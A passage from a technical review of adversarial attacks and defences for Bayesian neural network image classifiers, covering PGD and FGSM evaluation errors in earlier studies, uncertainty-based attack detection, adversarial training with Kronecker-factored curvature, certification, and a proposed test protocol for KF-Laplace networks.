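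Another sign of obfuscated gradients appears in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, where a model that predicts sets of classes keeps roughly the same accuracy as the FGSM perturbation grows. This is not proof, particularly because $\varepsilon$ stays small on MNIST. The study's PGD attack took ten steps of 1/255 each, so it could not change any pixel by more than about 0.039, however large $\varepsilon$ was.

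### Errors in the earlier code

Feng and colleagues re-examined every earlier robustness claim they knew of for Bayesian neural networks, except those without public code and those already refuted. The table gives MNIST accuracy for the networks from the two papers on vanishing gradients. The re-evaluation used $\varepsilon=0.3$, the default in the original attack code.

| Posterior | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
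|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original code averaged the gradients of the separate losses. It also applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software is designed for logits and applies another. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%. The loss is then 1.46 for a perfect prediction and can never exceed 2.46.

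Very large logits could also make the attacks fail. If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero, and the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged, because they step by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching for perturbations, which reduces a lead of 110 to 1.1 and restores a usable gradient. They then tested the perturbations on the original, unscaled network.

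These corrections leave the theorem intact. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to show its effect in real networks, but say they do not dispute the theorem.

The code for a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a regularisation term to Bayesian training, had other faults. It computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network, and its PGD step size was at least 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that size, each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so PGD cannot reach the values in between. After corrections, accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.3$ fell from 25.30% to 8.63% under FGSM and from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD.

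### Did mutual information detect attacks?

Smith and Gal had made the main claim about detection. They fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with dropout before the final layer, and averaged 20 dropout passes per prediction. They measured how often a randomly chosen attacked image had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is chance. The harmless images were unaltered photographs and photographs with random noise.

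Against an iterative attack that changed each pixel by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, mutual information scored 72.8% and predictive entropy only 7.1%. Judged by entropy, the network was therefore usually more certain about attacked images than harmless ones, and only mutual information seemed useful. Against a one-step attack of the same size, mutual information scored 55.7%.

Smith and Gal did not regard dropout as a convincing defence. They mapped the uncertainty of a network trained on MNIST and found "holes", regions where the network was confident about meaningless images. Their table does not support their other conclusion, that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. All six attacks changed the label more often with dropout than without it. The iterative attack above, for example, changed it in 90.0% of cases with dropout and 75.7% without.

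Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. The first was the double softmax. The second was that the normalisation layers stayed in training mode, so they rescaled each image's activations using the other images in its batch. Because the code processed unaltered, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, the uncertainty could reflect which batch an image came from. The third was that the code capped the noisy photographs' pixel values at 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This made the photographs nearly identical and gave them very low mutual information. They counted as harmless, so this raised the detector's score.

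With the faults corrected, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest, whether the detector used total uncertainty or mutual information. Feng and colleagues did not recompute Smith and Gal's scores, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the 72.8%.

### New tests on four kinds of posterior

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks to compare Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one that fits a distribution over the weights and one over the functions the network computes. At each of 40 PGD steps, the attacker drew ten networks from the posterior and followed the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. The defender averaged the predictions of 100 networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10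 at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.18 | 1.10 | 23.95 | 4.74 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.44 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.19 | 0.52 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Variational, weights | 2.60 | 0.64 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Variational, functions | 41.94 | 0.60 | 43.85 | 5.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the function-based network is almost 20 points more accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM. A study using only FGSM would report this as a substantial gain, but under PGD the difference is less than half a point. On MNIST, the same method kept 41.94% accuracy under FGSM and 0.60% under PGD. FGSM does not rank the methods usefully either, since the differences it shows on MNIST nearly all disappear under PGD. Some studies still use FGSM alone, including *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which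 bases its robustness claim for CIFAR-10 on this attack.

These values of $\varepsilon$ are standard and large enough to make ordinary networks fail almost completely, so a modest advantage might show up only at smaller values. Feng and colleagues tested smaller values and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks there either. Accuracy at those values varied a great deal with the random seed and the training settings, so a single favourable run is weak evidence of an advantage.

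Of the four methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the exact posterior most closely, so its failure is the strongest evidence that Bayesian networks have no general advantage. But the network it was tested on had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger networks.

### Attacking the label and the uncertainty together

A system that rejects uncertain inputs needs a stronger test, because the attacker has to make the prediction both wrong and confident. Feng and colleagues use a two-stage attack called PGD+. It takes 40 steps to move the prediction away from the label the network originally gave, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy while staying within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.

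The order matters because lowering the entropy tends to strengthen whichever label the network currently predicts. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ to be a stronger attack than one that spends 80 steps on accuracy alone or on a weighted sum of the two goals.

They tested attack detection on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. For each rejection rate from 0% to 99%, they discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, then averaged the accuracies. If the network gets every unaltered image right and every attacked one wrong, random rejection scores 50%. They give 87.5% as the score for perfect detection and 12.5% for a detector that rejects all the unaltered images first.

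Those two limits assume that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate, but it follows a curve because it is calculated only over the images that remain. With perfect detection, accuracy after rejecting a quarter of the images is $0.5/0.75=67\%$, compared with 75% on a straight line. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%, so some detectors were even closer to complete failure than the published limits suggest.

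| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | – |
| Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Variational, functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

Every score except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's on MNIST is well below 50%, so these detectors reject unaltered images before attacked ones. PGD on the label was enough to cause this for three of the methods, although it did not target the uncertainty. FGSM was not enough, and the function-based network scored 88.5% on MNIST under that attack, partly because many of its predictions were still correct.

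Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored about 60% on MNIST, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which images had been attacked. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored below chance. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which overstates the MNIST result. However, they did not tune their attacks for maximum damage, so the 60% is an upper bound on how well the detector withstands attack.

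Uncertainty about unfamiliar images was equally fragile. In another test, half of the images were digits and half were clothing, which a digit classifier should reject. The attack changed only the clothing images, to make the network confident about them. The function-based network's score for separating the two groups fell from 84.1% to 15.5%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again held up best, but its score still fell to 47.2%.

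### Attacks without gradients

If averaging makes the gradient uninformative, an attacker can search without it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2021) adapts three methods. One estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the averaged prediction. Another trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions, then attacks the imitation. The third is a genetic algorithm, which starts from random perturbations within $\varepsilon$, keeps those that raise the loss most, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats.

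On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, but the genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective. This is another of the warning signs, because an attack that uses only outputs should not beat one that also uses gradients. The PGD attack was weak, with only five steps, and it followed an average of loss gradients. The high accuracy under PGD is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

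The study's most relevant result for KF-Laplace concerns SWAG, which also places a single Gaussian around one trained solution but estimates its spread from the training path instead of the curvature. Under the same five-step PGD, SWAG's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. More generally, Yuan and colleagues found that PGD worked better against cruder approximations to the posterior. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD beat the other attacks for every posterior except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's.

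### Attacks on uncertainty in 2025

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* includes a test in which the attacker both raises the network's uncertainty on familiar images and lowers it on unfamiliar ones. The target was a variational network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST, and the unfamiliar images were letters. The attack limited the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly.

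Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. At a length of 0.5, either attack nearly removed the entropy difference between digits and letters, and accuracy on the images the system kept fell sharply at every threshold. Making the network uncertain about ordinary digits is harmful even when the labels stay correct, because the system then rejects inputs it should accept.

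The same study tested how much the attacker needs to know. On a wine-quality task, attackers who knew the training data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as those with full knowledge. Attackers with only a third of the data did worse but still changed the prediction substantially. Secrecy helped more in a simple linear model with artificial data, where an attacker who had different data and assumed a different prior could not raise the uncertainty at all. These results suggest that hiding the posterior covariance would not reliably protect a KF-Laplace network.

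Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, attacked another undefended variational network on MNIST with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 2. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 32% under a one-step attack and to 6% under 50 steps of PGD.

Accuracy was 53% under the attack called PGD+, much higher than under plain PGD. The second stage of this attack is described as raising the entropy, whereas the version by Feng and colleagues lowers it. Raising the entropy weakens a wrong prediction and can bring the correct label back, which may explain the higher accuracy. Studies that report results for "PGD+" should therefore state what the second stage does and also report results under plain PGD.

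### Does this carry over to KF-Laplace?

Feng and colleagues did not test a Laplace approximation, and they warn that their findings may not hold for other ways of approximating the posterior. Their findings on robust accuracy seem most likely to apply to KF-Laplace. With linearised prediction and two classes, the KF-Laplace network always gives the same label as the MAP network, so it misclassifies the same attacked images. With sampled prediction and a narrow posterior, the sampled networks stay close to the MAP network, and ordinary networks like it kept only 1.10% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. The SWAG result also supports extending the robust accuracy findings to KF-Laplace.

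The robustness of a wide posterior with sampled prediction is harder to judge, because the averaged prediction can differ a lot from the MAP network's. But such posteriors often ruin accuracy on unaltered images, which leaves little accuracy for an attack to reduce. It would be surprising if some intermediate width gave substantial robust accuracy when Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not, but no published experiment rules it out.

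There is less evidence about detection. Ritter and colleagues claimed an advantage for KF-Laplace only against simple attacks. The methods that Feng and colleagues broke with PGD had seemed to detect FGSM attacks well, so success against a simple attack is weak evidence of success against stronger ones. However, those methods use approximations with different shapes from a KF-Laplace posterior, whose variance can be large in directions that an attack disturbs. KF-Laplace will probably fail to detect stronger attacks too, but this is less certain than the prediction about accuracy.

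### A test protocol for a KF-Laplace network

A convincing test would attack sampled and linearised predictions separately, since the two can behave very differently even when they come from the same posterior. It would report accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images for several prior precisions. An attack on linearised prediction has to differentiate the logits' variance as well as their mean, which requires second derivatives of the network because the variance depends on the derivatives $J(x)$. An attack on sampled prediction targets the prediction averaged over weight draws.

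Ten draws per step is a reasonable starting point, with fresh draws at each step so that the perturbation is not fitted to one set of networks. Ten may still be too few, because the correct gradient is a ratio of two averages, and estimating both from the same few draws biases the result. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* removes this bias by randomly varying the number of draws and reweighting the results. A simpler check is to repeat the attack with 50 or 100 draws on a few hundred images. If accuracy falls, ten were not enough. The final prediction should average at least 100 new draws.

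Forty steps with ten draws per step take 400 gradient passes per image, each of which runs a network forward and then backward. The table shows the computation required for one image and for the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set.

| Attack | Passes per image | Passes for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the MAP network, 40 steps | 40 | 400,000 |
| PGD on the average, 40 steps, 10 draws | 400 | 4 million |
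| PGD+, 80 steps, 10 draws | 800 | 8 million |
| PGD on the average, 40 steps, 100 draws | 4,000 | 40 million |

Testing five prior precisions multiplies the figures in the last three rows by five. The MAP attack doesn't need repeating if the trained weights stay the same, so it also takes the least computation. The tester should run it first and check whether its perturbations fool the averaged prediction. Those perturbations can then be starting points for attacks on the average. Feng and colleagues used this approach on the cats-and-dogs network when PGD's gradients began to shrink. They attacked the network with dropout switched off, then lowered the uncertainty starting from the resulting perturbations, and brought accuracy down to 2%.

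At every step, the tester should record how many images have a gradient of exactly zero. Passing the logarithm of the averaged probabilities to standard attack software prevents the double softmax, because the softmax of $\log\bar p$ is $\bar p$. Normalisation layers should stay in evaluation mode. Testers should also look for the five warning signs of Athalye and colleagues, who suggest a random search of 100,000 or more points. With ten draws per point, that search would take at least a million forward passes per image, so it makes sense to search on the MAP network first and test only the most damaging points on the averaged prediction. Such checks remain in use; *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, confirms that attacks on its defence get stronger with more iterations, and also tests it with AutoAttack.

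The tester should increase the perturbation size until the network fails. On MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows the attacker to turn every image the same grey, so accuracy well above 11% at that size means the attack is too weak. If the network still seems robust at standard sizes, the tester should run AutoAttack on a fixed set of weight draws, which keeps the target stable, and then use new draws to check whether the perturbations work in general. An image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails, including those transferred from the MAP network.

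If the claim is that the system detects attacks, the tester should set the rejection threshold on unaltered validation images and then run a two-stage attack whose second stage lowers the entropy. The main result is the share of attacked images that the system accepts and misclassifies. The tester should also try to raise the system's uncertainty on images it classifies correctly and report how many of them it then rejects.

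The comparison needs the MAP network with the same weights, to isolate the effect of the posterior, and an adversarially trained network, to show what a deliberate defence can achieve. The adversarially trained network must be a strong baseline. In the experiments by Arce and colleagues, a network trained on one-step attacks kept 14% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while one trained on a random mixture of attacks kept 70%. A KF-Laplace network with 30% accuracy would look robust compared with the first network but not the second.

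## Can curvature help when the network is also trained against attacks?

Adversarial training is the defence a KF-Laplace network would have to match. Researchers have also combined it with Kronecker-factored curvature and with Bayesian networks. These methods use curvature and weight distributions differently, and only some average over a posterior when they predict.

### Training on the worst case

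Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the most damaging permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta,\,x_n+\eta,\,y_n).$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, the attacker's problem, at the current weights. The optimiser then updates the weights on the attacked images, and the two stages alternate. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient passes instead of one.

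A logistic classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ shows the effect on the weights, because here the inner problem has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}(x+\eta)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. In the earlier example with 400 unused inputs, the leftover weights now raise the training loss, so adversarial training shrinks them.

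Adversarial training became the standard defence because it withstood the attacks that broke most others. The usual test is now AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with a search for the nearest misclassified point and an attack that needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that, for most of them, the claimed robust accuracy was over ten percentage points too high. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

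Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked images, from about 94% to roughly 82% for a residual network on CIFAR-10. More training data helps, including high-quality synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling study in which the trend for CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% robust accuracy, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

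### From a generalisation bound to a penalty

*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation in adversarial training. The method is called second-order statistics optimisation (S2O), and *S2O* is also the title of an extended version of the paper.

It starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error that a classifier with random weights makes on new data. The bound compares the distribution $Q$ of those weights with a distribution $P$ that does not depend on the training data. With probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

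$$\text{error}\ \le\ \text{margin error}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6N/\tau)}{N-1}} .$$

The margin error is the share of training examples on which the true class does not lead every other class by more than a chosen margin $\gamma$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The bound also applies to the network at the centre of $Q$ if the random changes to the weights rarely move an output by more than $\gamma/4$.

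Earlier bounds of this kind assumed that the random changes to different weights are independent. Jin and colleagues allow correlations within a layer, as KFAC does. If $Q$ has mean $w$ and covariance $\sigma^2R$, where $R$ is a correlation matrix, and $P$ is a Gaussian around zero with covariance $\sigma^2I$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\sigma^2}-\ln\det R\Big).$$

For two weights with correlation 0.9, the determinant is $1-0.81=0.19$, which adds 0.83 to the divergence. Uncorrelated weights add nothing. The version of the bound for attacked inputs in *S2O* is

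$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \text{robust margin error}+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(nN/\tau)}{\gamma^2N}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the maximum length of an input, $n$ is the number of layers and $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean perturbation size. The quantity $\Phi$ grows with the weight matrices and with the correlations among their rows and columns. Lower correlations therefore tighten the bound in two places.

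The bound is much too loose to predict an error rate, because $\Phi$ contains the product of the layers' squared spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers with a norm of 2 each contribute a combined factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. The bound can still help in choosing what to penalise, but only experiments can show whether the penalty works.

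Several simplifications separate the bound from the penalty. Jin and colleagues replace the determinant and the largest eigenvalues with the sum of the squared entries of $R$. They prove that reducing this sum moves the other quantities in the right direction when all the correlations in a matrix are equal, and they rely on simulations for the general case. To estimate $R$, they use the KF-Laplace covariance $\bar A^{-1}\otimes\bar B^{-1}$, but keep only the activation factor. They normalise its inverse,

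$$C_{ij}=\frac{[\bar A^{-1}]_{ij}}{\sqrt{[\bar A^{-1}]_{ii}\,[\bar A^{-1}]_{jj}}},$$

and add $\alpha\big(\|C_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|C_{\text{attacked}}\|_F^2\big)$ to the adversarial training loss. Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and the two matrices come from unaltered and attacked images. In the experiments of the extended version, the penalty covers only the last layer.

Suppose the layer has two input features whose average squares are 1 and whose average product is 0.8. The off-diagonal entries of $C$ are then −0.8, and $\|C\|_F^2$ is $2+2\times0.64=3.28$. If the average product falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to 2.08, close to its minimum of 2. S2O therefore discourages features from being active together. The penalty does not include the output factor $\bar B$, so training could increase the correlations there without raising the penalty.

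### How much robust accuracy does the penalty add?

The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with and without S2O, under attacks that change each pixel by at most about 8/255. "Plain" is the min-max training described above. TRADES adds a penalty on the difference between predictions for unaltered and attacked images, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training. MART treats misclassified images differently, and AVMixup trains on interpolated images with softened labels.

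| Data and network | Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain | 52.8 → 55.1 | 47.1 → 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 53.8 → 55.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | TRADES | 56.8 → 58.3 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | TRADES and AWP | 59.7 → 61.1 | 56.2 → 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | MART | 58.3 → 59.3 | 51.2 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | AVMixup | 59.8 → 60.4 | 39.7 → 39.3 |
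| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Plain | 49.2 → 50.5 | 43.1 → 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Plain | 50.8 → 52.9 | 44.9 → 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Plain | – | 48.3 → 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Plain | 28.0 → 30.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | TRADES and AWP | 34.0 → 36.0 | 28.5 → 29.9 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | Plain | 60.9 → 64.8 | – |
| Imagenette, DeiT-S | Plain | – | 60.2 → 63.6 |

The gains under PGD are consistent but mostly small. The largest was for Euclidean perturbations of house-number images, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 76.2%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy usually improves by around one percentage point, although it falls slightly in two rows of the table. S2O raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a stronger baseline, a WideResNet also trained on a million synthetic images, only from 61.0% to 61.4%. Jin and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.4 points over three runs,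 so this gain could be noise.

The results also depend on the penalty strength $\alpha$. For plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.1% without the penalty, 48.5% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 46.5% at $\alpha=0.3$. Accuracy under PGD, however, was still 1.5 points higher at $\alpha=0.3$ than without the penalty, so some of the gain under PGD comes from images on which a better attack can still fool the network. Jin and colleagues used $\alpha=0.3$ by default but chose 0.1 for this network, the value with the best test accuracy under PGD.

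S2O seems to work by reducing overfitting. At $\alpha=0.1$, the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images shrank from 9.6 to 6.4 points. The penalty made each training epoch about 19% slower.

The Laplace approximation contributes to this improvement only by estimating the correlations to penalise during training. The finished network has one set of weights and uses no posterior, sampling or linearisation at prediction time. A designer could add the same penalty on feature activations without referring to a posterior.

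### Adv-BNN and the averaged attack

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, do average over a weight distribution. They train a variational network, which learns a separate mean and variance for each weight, on attacked images:

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\sum_n\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ell(\theta,x_n+\eta,y_n)\big].$$

On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.035$ (about 9/255), the reported accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for a variational network with adversarial training and 31.1% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Without adversarial training, the variational network was no more robust than an undefended one.

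Liu and colleagues' attack drew one new set of weights at each step. They expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and found that accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps to 1,000. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) instead averaged the gradient over several draws at every step. He tested only STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs, because the published code for the other data sets had problems. He also tuned the ordinary adversarial training better than the original study had.

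| Network and attack | Unaltered | $\varepsilon=0.035$ | $\varepsilon=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradient | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN retrained on the averaged attack, averaged gradient | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Attacking with the averaged gradient removed the Bayesian network's advantage. Retraining on this stronger attack restored a small advantage, which Zimmermann thinks may be due to the choice of training settings. His attack still raised the average of the separate losses rather than the loss of the averaged prediction, so the Bayesian networks' true robust accuracy may be even lower.

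### Certificates for a fixed set of networks

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation within $\varepsilon$, including those that no attack has tried. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, train Bayesian networks to have one. They replace the likelihood of each training label with a weighted average,

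$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,\theta)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(y\mid x+\eta,\theta),$$

with $\lambda=0.25$. Weights at which the network is easy to attack then have a lower posterior probability.

Computing the minimum exactly is intractable, so they use a lower bound from *interval bound propagation*, which tracks a range of possible values for every unit. If a layer's inputs have centres $\mu$ and radii $r$, its outputs have centres $W\mu+b$ and radii $|W|r$, where $b$ holds the biases. For example, two inputs in the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, with weights 2 and −1, give an output between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges are always valid but can be too wide, because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both equal an input that can change by 0.1 either way, the method gives their difference a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the difference is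 always zero.

To certify a prediction, Wicker and colleagues compute these bounds for each network drawn from the posterior. They average the lower bounds for the true class and the upper bounds for every other class. If the true class still has the highest average, no permitted perturbation can change the predicted label.

For networks trained on interval bounds, up to 75% of MNIST test images and 73% of Fashion-MNIST images were certified at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 50% of CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon=1/255$. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were only an eighth of the usual 8/255, and the networks' ordinary accuracy was about 60%. Networks trained on PGD attacks instead kept about 80% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, but none of the images were certified. This does not prove that these networks are vulnerable, since the bounds may be too loose for networks that were not trained with them.

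A later attack cannot invalidate a correctly computed certificate, but the certificate applies only to the weights drawn. If the defender draws new weights for each prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical. Wicker and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best for non-Bayesian networks, so it does not show that averaging over a posterior adds robustness.

They tested five ways of approximating the posterior, and none was a Laplace approximation. SWAG, which fits a single Gaussian and most resembles KF-Laplace, gave the 75% on MNIST and the 50% on CIFAR-10. The certification step needs only a fixed set of sampled weights, so it would also work for KF-Laplace with sampled prediction. Without the special training, KF-Laplace's certified share would probably be near zero, as it was for all five methods.

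### A distribution over attackers

Arce and colleagues treat the attack itself as uncertain. Their framework gives each training image $x$ a probability distribution over attacked versions $x'$, which may depend on the weights, and uses the likelihood

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)=\mathbb E_{x'\mid x,\theta}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big].$$

Adversarial training is the limiting case in which all the probability is on the worst version and the network has a single set of weights.

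Averaging over attacks does not guarantee robustness to the worst one. Suppose ten attacks are equally likely, and nine of them leave the true class with a probability of 0.9 while the tenth reduces it to 0.01. The average probability is 0.81, which gives a loss of 0.21, but the loss under the tenth attack is 4.6. For tractability, Arce and colleagues instead minimise the average of the losses, which is 0.56 in this example. This gives the worst attack more influence than averaging the probabilities does, but still much less than adversarial training would.

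In the MNIST tests, with perturbations of Euclidean length 2, training on one-step attacks with added Gaussian noise gave 67% accuracy under 50-step PGD, almost as much as training on the mixture of attacks. The adversarially trained baseline, whose accuracy was only 14%, had trained on one-step attacks without the noise. It was also weak on unaltered digits, with 87% accuracy compared with 96% for the undefended network. The multi-step PGD training that Mądry and colleagues introduced would have been a fairer comparison.

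Arce and colleagues also tested defences that leave training unchanged and try to infer the original image from the attacked one. Their accuracy was 77% and 81% under PGD, but only 87% and 89% on unaltered digits, and they need the whole training set for every prediction. An attacker who knows about the inference step can target it, so these defences should also be tested against an attack designed to do that. The experiments did not include AutoAttack.

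### KFAC as an optimiser

Kronecker-factored curvature may also affect robustness by speeding up training, which was its original use. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that ordinary training stops before the weights have settled in directions where the data vary little. For a simple data distribution, they prove that gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $(\sigma_{\text{high}}/\sigma_{\text{low}})^2$ to converge in those directions, where $\sigma_{\text{high}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{low}}$ are the standard deviations of the data in the directions of high and low variation. Convergence therefore takes a hundred times as long when the ratio is 10 as when it is 1. Dividing each step by the curvature removes the dependence on this ratio.

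Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unaltered images for 1,000 epochs, with the Adam optimiser alone or with KFAC. Under PGD at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the KFAC networks kept about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Robustness also rose with Adam alone, but more slowly. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of Adam alone gave about 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$, more than the 47% they cite for adversarial training.

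These results should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on them. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and further training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the logits. Rounding can then distort or erase the gradient that PGD follows, as it did in the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-examined. Dividing the logits by a constant during the attack would test for this, as would AutoAttack, which includes an attack whose loss does not change when all the logits grow by the same factor. Longer training did not improve robustness in networks with batch normalisation. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of decision boundary.

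Even if the gains are real, they don't show whether a KF-Laplace posterior would improve robustness. KFAC here changes which weights training reaches, and the network then predicts with that single set of weights. Fitting a posterior to such a network could be difficult. When the network is almost certain about every training image, the Gauss-Newton curvature is close to zero, so the prior precision would determine most of the posterior's width.

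### A Laplace posterior around adversarially trained weights

No known study fits a KF-Laplace posterior to an adversarially trained network and attacks its predictions. The closest evidence is Zimmermann's retrained Adv-BNN, whose learned weight distribution added 0.6 points at $\varepsilon=0.035$ and 2.6 at $\varepsilon=0.07$.

With two classes and linearised prediction, the posterior cannot change any predicted label, so it could only help by improving the uncertainty estimates. But *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues, from theory and experiments, that adversarial training alone makes these estimates harder to manipulate. A test would therefore have to show that the posterior improves on the adversarially trained network's own confidence.

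It is also unclear which images to use when computing the curvature. Adversarial training does not minimise the loss on unaltered images, so the gradient of that loss is generally not zero at the trained weights. The Laplace expansion then keeps its first-order term, and a Gaussian centred on these weights is no longer a proper approximation of the posterior for unaltered data.

Computing the curvature on attacked images matches the training loss better, but it could make the posterior less uncertain about attacks. In the example with 400 unused inputs, an attack that changed each of them by 0.1 added 4 to the logit's variance when the prior precision was 1. Suppose the curvature comes from 60,000 training images with this same attack, and that $p(1-p)$ averages 0.05. The curvature along the attack's direction is then $60{,}000\times0.05\times400\times0.1^2=12{,}000$. With the other weights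 fixed, the attack adds only $4/12{,}001$, or about 0.0003, to the variance. The variance would therefore be almost useless for detecting the attack that the network was trained against.

The adversarial loss can also lack the curvature that a Laplace approximation needs. For the logistic classifier, the attack adds $\varepsilon|w_j|$ for each weight, which has a corner at zero. Adversarial training pushes the weights of unused inputs towards zero, where the second derivative does not exist. Computing the curvature on a fixed set of attacked images hides this problem because it ignores how the attack would change with the weights.
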